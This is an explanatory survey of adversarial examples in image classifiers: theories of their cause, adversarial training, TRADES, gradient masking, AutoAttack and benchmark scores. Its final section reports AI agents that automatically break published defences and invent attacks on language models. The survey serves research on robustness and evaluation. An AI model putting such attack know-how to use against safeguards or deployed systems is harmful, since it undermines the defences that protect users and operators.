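Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples might be extremely rare yet densely scattered, like the rational numbers among the real numbers. A test set would then almost never contain one, even though nearly every image would have one nearby. Later geometric arguments do not require this dense scattering.

Suppose each of 3,072 input values is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs. A theorem about the normal distribution implies that at least half of all inputs are within a straight-line distance of 2.33 of an error, whatever shape the region of errors has. This distance is short compared with the roughly 55 between a typical input and the average input. Random noise of length 2.33 would rarely reach an error. If the boundary of the error region is flat,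 the noise typically moves an input only about 0.04 towards it.

This explains the gap between noise and attacks without assuming anything about how the network works. But photographs are not independent normal draws, since neighbouring pixels resemble each other. The classes may form separate clusters with wide empty spaces between them, in which case the theorem's conclusion need not hold. The theorem would also apply to a person who was wrong on 1% of inputs. People do not seem to be fooled by faint changes in this way, so geometry alone cannot explain why networks are.

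### Patterns that predict but are fragile

In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and others proposed that adversarial examples arise from faint patterns in image data that people do not notice but that help predict the label. A network trained for accuracy learns these patterns along with the shapes that people use, and an attacker can then change the patterns without altering anything a person would see.

They supported this with an experiment in which they altered training images to push a network towards wrong labels, then gave the images those labels. To a person, the images looked mislabelled, but a new network trained on them learned to classify ordinary images correctly. The visible content did not match the labels, so the useful information must have been in the faint changes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) lists this result among the facts that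 any theory should explain.

The idea explains transfer well, since networks trained on similar photographs would pick up the same fragile patterns. It also answers the question that linearity leaves open, because a network improves its test accuracy by spreading its weights over faint patterns. It does not predict which patterns a given attack will use.

### Features that overlap inside a network

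Work from 2025 and 2026 looks for the cause in how networks store information. Many researchers think that a network represents each feature, such as "has wheels", as a direction in the space of its internal activations. A layer with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other. Networks seem to represent many more features than that by letting the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. If feature i is active with strength aᵢ and has direction vᵢ, of length one, then the network's reading of feature j is

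aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

Interference is the sum of what other active features add to a feature's reading because they overlap with it. Few features are active on an ordinary image, so interference stays small, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 100 features each overlap with "has wheels" by 0.05, activating each with a strength of 0.1 raises the "has wheels" reading by 0.5, even in a picture without wheels.

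Stevinson and colleagues tested their theory on an artificial task in which every input value was evidence for one class and the right answer was the class with the most evidence. This let them recompute the right answer after an attack, and they counted an attack as successful only if that answer had stayed the same. When the network had fewer internal dimensions than classes, the input changes found by projected gradient descent closely matched the ones the theory predicted, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

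They also varied how strongly the evidence for different classes was correlated. With independent evidence, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred between them. The arrangements were nearly the same when the evidence was strongly correlated across all the classes, and 98% of attacks transferred.

The results for image classifiers are less clear. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and narrowed the last layer before the output. They measured how well the overlap between class directions predicted an attack's side effects on classes other than the original and the target. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. Since they measured it on successful attacks, attacks on the wider network succeeded with little help from this overlap.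 Overlap in earlier layers or something else might have been responsible. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but they do not conclude that it is necessary.

Gorton and Lewis suspect that overlap between a network's internal features could be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small artificial networks, they found that more overlap made attacks more damaging and that training against attacks reduced overlap. They could not change the overlap directly in ResNet18, a real image network, so they compared versions trained to withstand attacks of different strengths and tried to reconstruct each version's internal activations from a small set of features. Reconstruction worked better for the more robust versions, which they take as a sign of less overlap. This evidence is indirect, because the activations of a network that has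 learned to ignore fine detail might be easier to reconstruct anyway.

Neither the experiment with mislabelled images nor the artificial task shows whether fragile patterns or overlap is the main cause of adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis can explain the first result through overlap, by supposing that the faint changes activate combinations of useful features, and the artificial task contained no fragile patterns for a network to learn. A better test would reduce overlap in a real image network while keeping its training data and accuracy the same. Overlap would be the more likely main cause if attacks then became much harder, and fragile patterns if they stayed as easy.

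### The size of network that a smooth fit needs

In 2021 Bubeck and Sellke proved a "law of robustness" that concerns the size of the network. It uses the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input. A small constant means that the function is smooth and a faint change cannot move the output far. As *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) restates the result, a model with p parameters that fits n noisy examples of d values each must satisfy, up to logarithmic factors,

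Lip(f) ≳ s · √(nd/p)

where s is how far the training error falls below the noise level in the labels. To fit noisy labels, a model has to give different outputs for similar inputs. With few parameters there are few functions to choose from, and it is very unlikely that a smooth one among them will match the noise in every label. Keeping the constant small requires about n × d parameters. For MNIST that is 60,000 × 784, or 47 million, although simply fitting the labels takes far fewer.

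Several papers from 2026 extend the law. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* covers data with more extreme values than the original proof allowed. *The Price of Robustness* derives a similar requirement for classifiers. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* removes a limit on weight size, but only for two-layer networks, because Bubeck and Sellke had already built three-layer networks with huge weights that break the law.

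The assumptions about the data matter a great deal. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites a version for arbitrary bounded data in which the Lipschitz constant must grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d), where n is the number of examples and d is their dimension. For MNIST, 60,000^(1/784) is 1.014, so going from one example to 60,000 raises that bound by only 1.4%.

Even where the strong version of the law holds, it gives only a minimum size, and a network of that size may still not be smooth. A large Lipschitz constant also does not prove that adversarial examples exist. Szegedy and colleagues calculated upper bounds for AlexNet's eight layers, which multiply to about 790,000, and warned that only a small bound would be conclusive, because it would rule such examples out. The law offers a reason why small networks may be unable to fit noisy data smoothly, but it does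 not identify what an attacker exploits in any particular network.

### Hard cases for the definition

These explanations all assume that the network is wrong and the label is right, but a small change can make the label wrong. Erasing the top of a handwritten 9 can turn it into a 4. If this removes ten fully inked pixels, the change has an L2 size of √10, about 3.2. The fast attack on MNIST changed up to 784 pixels by 0.25 each, for an L2 size of up to 7, and left the digits readable. An L2 limit of 7 would therefore allow both changes, and a network that predicted "9" for every image within that limit would be wrong about the erased one. An L-infinity limit of 0.25 excludes the erasure, but it also excludes small specks that don't affect how people read the digit. No choice of ε makes either distance match human judgement in every case, so the definition needs the third condition.

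It is harder to decide whether a network has made an error when an altered image also misleads people. Suppose a photograph of a cat is altered so that most viewers call it a dog. A network that answers "dog" is right if the true label is what careful viewers would say, but both the network and the viewers are wrong if the true label is the animal that was photographed. Benchmarks keep the original label, so they would record an error. Defining the label by the actual object makes more sense for road signs, since a stop sign still applies to drivers who misread it.

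A sticker on a real stop sign clearly leaves the true label alone, but it fits the rest of the definition badly. The permitted set has to specify the area, position and colours of the stickers instead of a small ε. The attacker also cannot choose a new change for every image. One design has to work from many distances and angles and in different light. A technique called expectation over transformation handles this by averaging the loss over many simulated views v:

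minimise over δ: Eᵥ[ L(θ, v(x + δ), l) ]

A single δ must work for all the views, so the attack can do no more damage than a separate δ for each view, chosen from the same permitted set, and it usually does less. Researchers have still made such attacks work on other systems. For example, they have printed spectacle frames that cause face recognition to miss the wearer or mistake them for someone else.

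Attackers outside the laboratory often construct adversarial examples without optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. The researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring images. These pages meet the everyday definition because someone altered them deliberately to get past a classifier, but the attackers did not limit their changes to any ε.

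## Adversarial training and what it costs

Adversarial training is the most widely used defence against adversarial examples. It trains the network on attacked images with their original labels, looking for the weights with the lowest worst-case risk:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. Mądry and colleagues made this objective standard in 2017, though they traced its form to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions, published from 1939 onwards. They valued it because a worst-case loss close to zero would guarantee that no permitted change to an image could make the network's answer wrong.

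### The first results

Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained a network on a mixture of clean and attacked digits in 2014. Their loss gave equal weight to each image and to its fast-gradient-sign version:

½ L(θ, x, y) + ½ L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y)

Recomputing the attacked MNIST digits throughout training kept the attack targeted at the network's current weights. The network's error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its error rate on ordinary digits averaged 0.78%, compared with 1.14% for a network of the same size trained without attacks. When it misclassified an attacked digit, though, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

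As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise added, of the same maximum size. Those networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of attacked digits, depending on the type of noise. The benefit of adversarial training therefore came from searching for harmful changes. The 17.9% figure has a narrow scope because they tested the network with the same one-step attack they had used to train it.

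### One training step

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255. Each training step went as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and add a random change within the budget to each one.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run seven steps of projected gradient descent, each of size 2, to raise the loss.
3. Hold the attacked images fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
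4. Move the weights a small step against that gradient.

The next time training reaches the same image, the search starts again from a new random point.

The third step looks questionable, because a change in the weights can also change which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, from 1967, explains why the method can ignore this. Suppose the worst permitted change to an image gives a loss of 2.0 and the next worst gives 1.5. A small enough change in the weights leaves the first on top, so the worst-case loss and the loss at that one perturbation are the same function nearby and have the same slope. If the worst perturbation δ* is unique and the loss is smooth in the weights, then

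∇θ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

Mądry and colleagues also stated a corollary that when several perturbations are equally bad, the gradient at any one of them gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. The same problem arises when two perturbations, A and B, both give a loss of 2.0 and the slopes for two of the weights are (2, 1) under A and (−2, 1) under B. A step of 0.1 times A's gradient lowers the first weight by 0.2 and the second by 0.1. If the slopes stay constant, the loss under A falls to 1.5 but the loss under B rises to 2.3, which increases the worst-case loss. Lowering only the second weight by 0.1 would reduce both losses to 1.9.

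Latorre and colleagues proposed a method that finds several adversarial examples and combines their gradients. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes it as a search for the best weighted mixture. In the example above, an equal mixture of the two gradients is (0, 1), the direction that lowers both losses. On CIFAR-10, the method raised robustness faster early in training, but the standard method did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, a common component that rescales activations. Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain why.

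Exact ties are probably rare in real networks, but near-ties may be common. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search 100,000 times on each of several images and found many widely separated perturbations with very similar losses.

### When the search falls short

A network trained against a weak attack can learn to defeat that attack without becoming robust. Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network in three ways and measured its accuracy on CIFAR-10:

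| Training | Clean images | One-step attack | 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Against a one-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Against a seven-step attack | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The second network did better on images altered by the one-step attack than on clean ones. That attack produces such a restricted set of changes that the network could learn to recognise them. A longer search fooled it every time. When the allowed perturbation is smaller, the loss is closer to linear around each image, and one step finds nearly the same perturbation as many steps do.

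Even projected gradient descent usually finds a local maximum of the loss rather than the worst point in all of S. Mądry and colleagues argued that training still makes progress because a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller set S′, and the update lowers the worst-case loss over S′. The update is not guaranteed to lower the worst-case loss over the rest of S.

*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that an update can be misleading when the search stops well short of the maximum, and notes that practitioners generally stop it early. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves that training converges if every search comes close enough to the maximum. But even a perfect search is not always enough. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023)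 shows that when the attacker and the classifier take turns making their best response to each other, the process can fail to settle even for a linear classifier, although a stable and robust solution exists.

Another objection is that the attacker maximises cross-entropy, although researchers care about errors. Both the attacker and the network use cross-entropy because an error count has no useful gradient. This is reasonable for the network, because cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error, so lowering it pushes the error down. But the attacker raises that bound, which need not raise the error. Suppose one perturbation gives three classes the probabilities 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and another gives 0.45, 0.55 and 0, where the first class is correct. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would choose the first perturbation because its loss is higher, 0.92 against 0.80,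 even though only the second causes an error.

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre et al., 2023) concludes that this substitution removes the guarantee that made the objective attractive. In the paper's version, the attacker aims directly for a wrong label while the network still minimises cross-entropy. The resulting networks were about as robust as those from standard adversarial training, so the flaw seems to matter less for measured robustness than for the theory.

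### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of clean images that the network misclassifies. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but would misclassify after some change of size at most ε. One of their CIFAR-10 networks classified 84.92% of clean images and 56.61% of attacked images correctly. Its natural error was therefore 15.08%, and its measured robust error, the share of attacked images it misclassified, was 43.39%. The difference, 28.31%, was its measured boundary error.

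Their method, TRADES, has a loss with a term for each part:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over δ in S of L(f(x), f(x + δ))

Here f(x) is the network's softmax output. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second term, which doesn't use the label, penalises any difference between the outputs for the original and altered images. This pushes the boundaries between classes away from the data. The search for the altered image has to start from a slightly randomised copy of the original, because at the original itself the two outputs are identical and the second term's slope is zero.

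The number 1/λ sets how much weight the second term gets. Zhang and colleagues varied it on small networks, with a budget of 0.1 for MNIST and 0.031 for CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| 1/λ | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.41% | 91.09% | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 99.28% | 94.75% | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 99.16% | 95.65% | 81.72% | 50.64% |

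On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the network's accuracy under attack by 24 points but lowered its accuracy on clean images by almost 10. On MNIST, accuracy on clean images fell by only a quarter of a point, probably because the digits are easier to classify.

A better method can also improve both scores at once. With 1/λ set to 1, a larger TRADES network reached 88.64% on clean images and 49.14% under attack, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. TRADES also won a 2018 competition on robust image classification with about 2,000 submissions. The attacks used in these tests were weaker than today's. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, tests networks with a standard set of attacks and lists the network that had scored 56.61% under attack at 53.08%.

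### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

In 2018 Dimitris Tsipras and others constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that matches the label 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, each drawn at random with a mean slightly on the label's side of zero. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean 0.03 from zero. Each alone predicts the label only slightly better than chance, but the sign of their average matches the label 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move all the means to the wrong side of zero, and the average then matches only 0.13% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Tsipras and others proved that any classifier with 99% ordinary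 accuracy on this problem has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

Zhang and colleagues offered a simpler example, a line divided into strips of width ε with alternating labels. The correct classifier makes no ordinary errors, but its robust error is 100% because an attack can move any point into a strip with the other label. A classifier that always answers "positive" has an ordinary error and a robust error of 50%, so it is more robust than the correct one. The example's weakness is that a point moved into the next strip has a new true label, so the correct classifier has made no mistake under the three-part definition of an adversarial example. The construction of Tsipras and others has a milder form of this weakness, since the attack reverses so much of the evidence that it would also fool an ideal statistician who did not know about it.

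Yao-Yuan Yang and others replied in 2020 that real image classes are much further apart than the usual perturbation budget of 0.031. The closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images with different labels differs by about 0.21 in L-infinity distance. If differently labelled images are always more than 2ε apart, a rule that gives any point the label of the nearest image in the collection is right everywhere within ε of every image. An accurate and robust classifier for those images therefore exists, and Yang and others blamed the trade-off between accuracy and robustness on training methods.

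A classifier that is both accurate and robust can exist and still be hard to learn. Giving each image the label of its nearest training image works on the training images but does badly on new photographs, because two pictures of cats can differ more in their pixels than a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) analysed linear regression problems in which a single rule has no error on either ordinary or perturbed inputs. Training on correctly labelled perturbed copies of a limited data set could still raise the error on ordinary inputs. On this account, part of the loss in accuracy comes from a shortage of data.

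Measurements indicate that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy for a given method and data set, but that the loss shrinks as both improve. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, used a different training method from Zhang and colleagues and found the same pattern, with more weight on robustness lowering clean accuracy on two sizes of network. Larger networks lose less accuracy. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13.3 points for a narrow network and 7.9 points for a network with layers ten times as wide.

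Croce and colleagues list many networks that share the WideResNet-28-10 design. With ordinary training, this design scores 94.78% on clean images and 0% under attack. An adversarially trained version from 2020 scored 89.48% and 62.76%, and one from 2023 scored 92.44% and 67.31%, so the gap in clean accuracy with the ordinary network fell from 5.3 points to 2.3. This comparison somewhat favors adversarial training, because both robust versions had extra training images and the ordinary one did not. The loss in clean accuracy was larger on ImageNet, where an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 2020 scored 12.5 points lower on clean images and reached 34.96% under attack.

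### The need for data

Also in 2018, Ludwig Schmidt and others studied two overlapping clouds of points in d dimensions. When the clouds have a suitable width, one labelled example is enough to learn an accurate classifier. To learn one that withstands L-infinity changes of a fixed size, any method needs a number of examples that grows roughly with √d. The need for extra examples can therefore come from the problem itself and not from a poor algorithm. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, √d is about 55, but the formula leaves out constants, so this is not an estimate for real photographs.

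One symptom of too little data is robust overfitting. More and colleagues describe it as continued adversarial training that lowers the worst-case loss on training images while performance on attacked test images gets worse. The usual remedy is to stop training early. Goodfellow and colleagues did a version of this in 2014. They found that the error on clean validation digits had stopped changing but the error on attacked validation digits had not, so they used the error on attacked digits to decide when to stop.

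Leslie Rice and others found in 2020 that early stopping alone could match the gains of nearly every method proposed since 2017. In RobustBench, their plain adversarial training scores 53.42%, slightly above TRADES, though on a wider network. Some of the apparent progress of those years therefore probably came from when researchers stopped training. Robey and colleagues report that their non-zero-sum version of adversarial training does not overfit in this way, which suggests that the objective also contributes to the overfitting.

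Adversarial training can lower accuracy under attack, which it is meant to raise, when there is very little training data. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) found this for some visible perturbations in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*, although adversarial training helped when there were enough examples.

Unlabelled images can fill some of the gap. The second term of TRADES needs no labels, so any relevant image can contribute to it. In robust self-training, an ordinary classifier labels the additional images, and a second network then trains on them adversarially. A WideResNet-28-10 trained in 2019 with unlabelled data reached 59.53% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

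### Images from diffusion models

Since 2021 the largest gains on CIFAR-10 have come with artificial training images. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from pictures, and can then produce new ones by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up in many small steps. The results below, from the tables of Croce and colleagues, are all for one large network design, WideResNet-70-16:

| Year | Additional training images | Clean | Under attack |
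|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | Real photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated images | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | Images from a better diffusion model | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The generated images from 2021 raised accuracy under attack by 9 points, about as much as extra photographs had. A version of ResNet-18, a much smaller network, scored 58.50% when trained with 100 million generated images, more than the large network scored without generated images.

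This is surprising because the 2021 generator had learned only from the original CIFAR-10 training set. The likely explanation is that adversarial training is very prone to memorising. A network that sees the same 50,000 images hundreds of times can learn to resist attacks on those images in particular. Generated images fill in the space between them, and the network sees each one only a few times. The 2023 result suggests that the quality of the generated images matters too, although the training recipe also changed between some rows.

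### Computing time

Each step of the search requires a full forward and backward pass through the network. A seven-step search takes seven passes and the weight update takes one more, so training takes about eight times as much computation as usual. Zhang and colleagues put the typical slowdown at more than ten times. Networks must also be larger. Mądry and colleagues found that a small network trained against a strong attack on MNIST gave every digit the same label, even though ordinary training could make it accurate. Using generated data also requires producing tens of millions of images.

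Zhang and colleagues cite two faster methods that they say bring the extra computation close to zero. Faster methods seem to give up some robustness. *You Only Propagate Once* scored 44.83% on robustness, compared with 53.08% for TRADES on the same network design. It was 2.3 points better on clean images, so part of the difference may come from a different balance between clean accuracy and robustness.

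### Current scores and the gap to people

These were the leading entries in the RobustBench tables as of May 2026. The date is when each result appeared.

| Images | Budget | Network | Clean | Under attack | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 2024 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% | February 2023 |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% | December 2023 |

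The ImageNet attacker has half the budget of the CIFAR-10 attacker in the first row, so the scores on the two datasets are not directly comparable. The dates may reflect slow upkeep as well as slow progress. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, recorded in August 2025 that nobody had updated the project's code since the end of March.

Brian Bartoldson and others produced the leading L-infinity entry for CIFAR-10 while studying how robustness grows with network size, the amount of data and the quality of generated images. They predicted that accuracy under attack would rise slowly and level off at about 90%, and judged that scaling alone could not practically take it far beyond their own result of roughly 74%. In a small test, they also showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network. They estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because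 some of the altered images no longer showed the original class. That estimate puts their best network about 16 points below people and 26 points below a perfect score.

### Protection against other kinds of change

Adversarial training protects best against the changes used in training, and its effect on other changes varies. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest level of artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, compared with 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% for three networks trained against L-infinity attacks. One explanation is that these three networks learn to ignore fine detail, which an attacker can easily alter, and rely on broad differences in brightness, which fog reduces. This explanation is consistent with the result for the road-sign network, which did worse than an ordinary one in heavy simulated rain.

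On CIFAR-10, adversarial training looks better when results are averaged over many corruptions. Across the full set of corruptions, an ordinary network scored 73.46%, one trained against L-infinity attacks 82.82% and one trained against L2 attacks 88.23%. The two robust networks were larger and had extra data, so the gain is not due to adversarial training alone. Methods designed for corruptions reached 92.78%. On ImageNet, a network trained against L-infinity attacks scored 36.09% on corrupted images, below the 39.48% of an ordinary ResNet-50.

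The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues helps explain why protection can be so specific. They found that its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and that each of those set every pixel below some brightness to zero. This completely removes small changes to dark pixels, which is ideal against an L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.3. Accuracy dropped sharply once the budget went slightly above that. An L2 attacker can put the whole budget into a few pixels and push them over the threshold. The network still did well against L2 attacks in their tests, but those attacks used a gradient-based search, and a thresholded pixel has no gradient for such a search to follow.

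Designers can include several kinds of change in S. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) does this for several distances, using a search that compares a step under each distance and takes the one that raises the loss most. Each added distance requires more computation, and fog, rain and stickers would each need their own description.

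## How robustness is tested and proved

Accuracy under attack, the figure in the RobustBench tables, is an upper bound on a network's true robust accuracy. If an attack finds a harmful change for 400 of 1,000 test images, the true figure is at most 60%. The attack may have missed harmful changes to the other 600, so a better attack can only lower that bound. A proof gives a lower bound. If it shows that no permitted change can make the network misclassify 350 of the images, the true figure is at least 35%.

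Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that one successful attack refutes a defence, while its designer has to show that no attack can succeed.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradient of the loss useless to an attacker but doesn't remove the input changes that fool the model. One example is thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of bits. With ten bits, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.67 doesn't change the code, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker which way to change the pixel. Raising it to 0.71 sets a seventh bit to 1, which may help to change the label.

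Athalye and colleagues describe three ways in which a defence can hide its gradient:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because of a step like thermometer encoding or because of numerical errors.
- Stochastic gradients depend on random choices the defence makes for each input, so a single calculation is a poor guide.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink towards zero or grow out of control, often because the defence passes the image through a network many times.

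They found a way around each type of defence. For a shattered gradient, the attacker runs the image through the real defence but replaces the step that shatters the gradient with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. For a random defence, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, as the sticker attacks average over many views. For a vanishing gradient, the attacker rewrites the problem using variables that avoid the repeated calculation.

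"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) to see how common hidden gradients were. All nine came with claims of white-box robustness but no proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the paper's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The table shows results for three of the seven, one of them with and without adversarial training.

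| Defence | Images | Accuracy its designers reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Rebuilding the image, for example from patches of clean images | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |

Adversarial training scored 47% without thermometer encoding, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. The network with the encoding had trained against an attack that the encoding had weakened. Averaging the gradient over many random choices defeated random resizing, although its designers had dismissed an attack over that many choices as "computationally impossible". The two defences that held up were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a variant of it.

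Several warning signs suggest that a defence is masking gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient-based attack missed.
- A larger budget does not help the attacker.
- Some images survive an attack with no budget at all to limit it, even though such an attacker could swap in a picture of something else.

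The thermometer paper itself contained one of these signs. Adversarial examples transferred from another network cut accuracy to 67%, while the designers' own white-box attack cut it only to 80%.

Masking can also happen by accident. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the predicted label the same for every image, but softmax may give the top class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. The computed gradient of the cross-entropy is then exactly zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this in a published CIFAR-10 defence, and dividing its scores by a constant made the attack work much better. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports the same fault in classifiers for voting ballots, where the trained networks were often so confident that the limited precision of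 computer arithmetic made the attack's gradients zero.

### Attacks built for one defence

An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is final, with full knowledge of how it works. Almost no defence papers included such a test in 2017, but by 2020 nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether these tests had become good enough. They tested 13 defences from three leading conferences and broke them all, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of an undefended network.

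They needed no new techniques. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had made the attack needlessly complicated, which made it harder to see why it was failing. Some had maximised a loss that was a poor proxy for error, so even finding its maximum might not have changed the label. One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, kept only the largest outputs in each layer and set the rest to zero. Small changes to the image altered which outputs survived, which made the gradient useless. Its designers intended this effect, although Athalye and colleagues had shown two years earlier why disrupting the gradient doesn't work as a defence.

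Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so the failure of all 13 is not an estimate of the failure rate for all defences. But they did not drop any defences after seeing the results. No single strategy worked on all 13, and they concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks.

### AutoAttack

Researchers still needed a way to compare hundreds of defences without designing an attack for each. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

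1. A version of projected gradient descent that raises the cross-entropy. It starts with steps of twice the budget and halves them when progress stalls, going back to the best image found so far.
2. The same search with a different loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong labels.
3. FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that flips the label.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries random changes, up to 5,000 per image.

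The loss in the second attack avoids the rounding problem. In its untargeted form, it is

−(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the score of the correct class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 5, 2 and 0, with the first class correct, the loss is −(5 − 2)/(5 − 0) = −0.6. It is still −0.6 for scores of 500, 200 and 0.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 networks from 35 papers, using a version of AutoAttack that needed slightly more compute. In all but one case, they measured a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 networks the drop was more than 10 points. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. RobustBench therefore lists the best known accuracy of each defence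 next to its AutoAttack score, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes.

### Recent re-evaluations and AI agents

Some recent defences still mask gradients. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and rebuild an image to try to remove the attacker's change. One compression model resisted attacks that used its own gradients but failed against black-box attacks and substitute gradients, which is the usual pattern for masking. A model that produced more realistic images kept most of its accuracy under every attack tried, and the attacks using its true gradients were the strongest or nearly the strongest. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, reports that defences that clean images with a diffusion model collapse when the tester computes the gradients correctly and samples the defence's randomness enough times. It recommends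 at least 50 random draws per test.

AI agents can now do part of this work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents a paper describing a defence, along with its code, and asked them to write a program that produces adversarial images. The researchers started with 612,495 papers but ended up with only 51 working implementations of published defences, because most of the code they tried did not run. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse.

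The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports higher scores than the first preprint. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the course defences but only 37% of the real research defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% and 13%. Research code is often messy and badly documented, which probably explains much of the gap. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents can probably break more. Carlini and colleagues also warn that a success on the benchmark does not prove the original defence is broken, since they sometimes had to simplify the code or guess its settings.

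These results weaken the 2020 conclusion that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, and two of the researchers who reached it, Carlini and Tramèr, helped to build the benchmark. In *Claudini* (2026), agents invented attacks on language models that outperformed existing attacks, and the paper proposes that any new defence should at least survive attacks by such agents. This would raise the standard of testing, but an agent's failure to break a defence would still not prove that the defence is robust.

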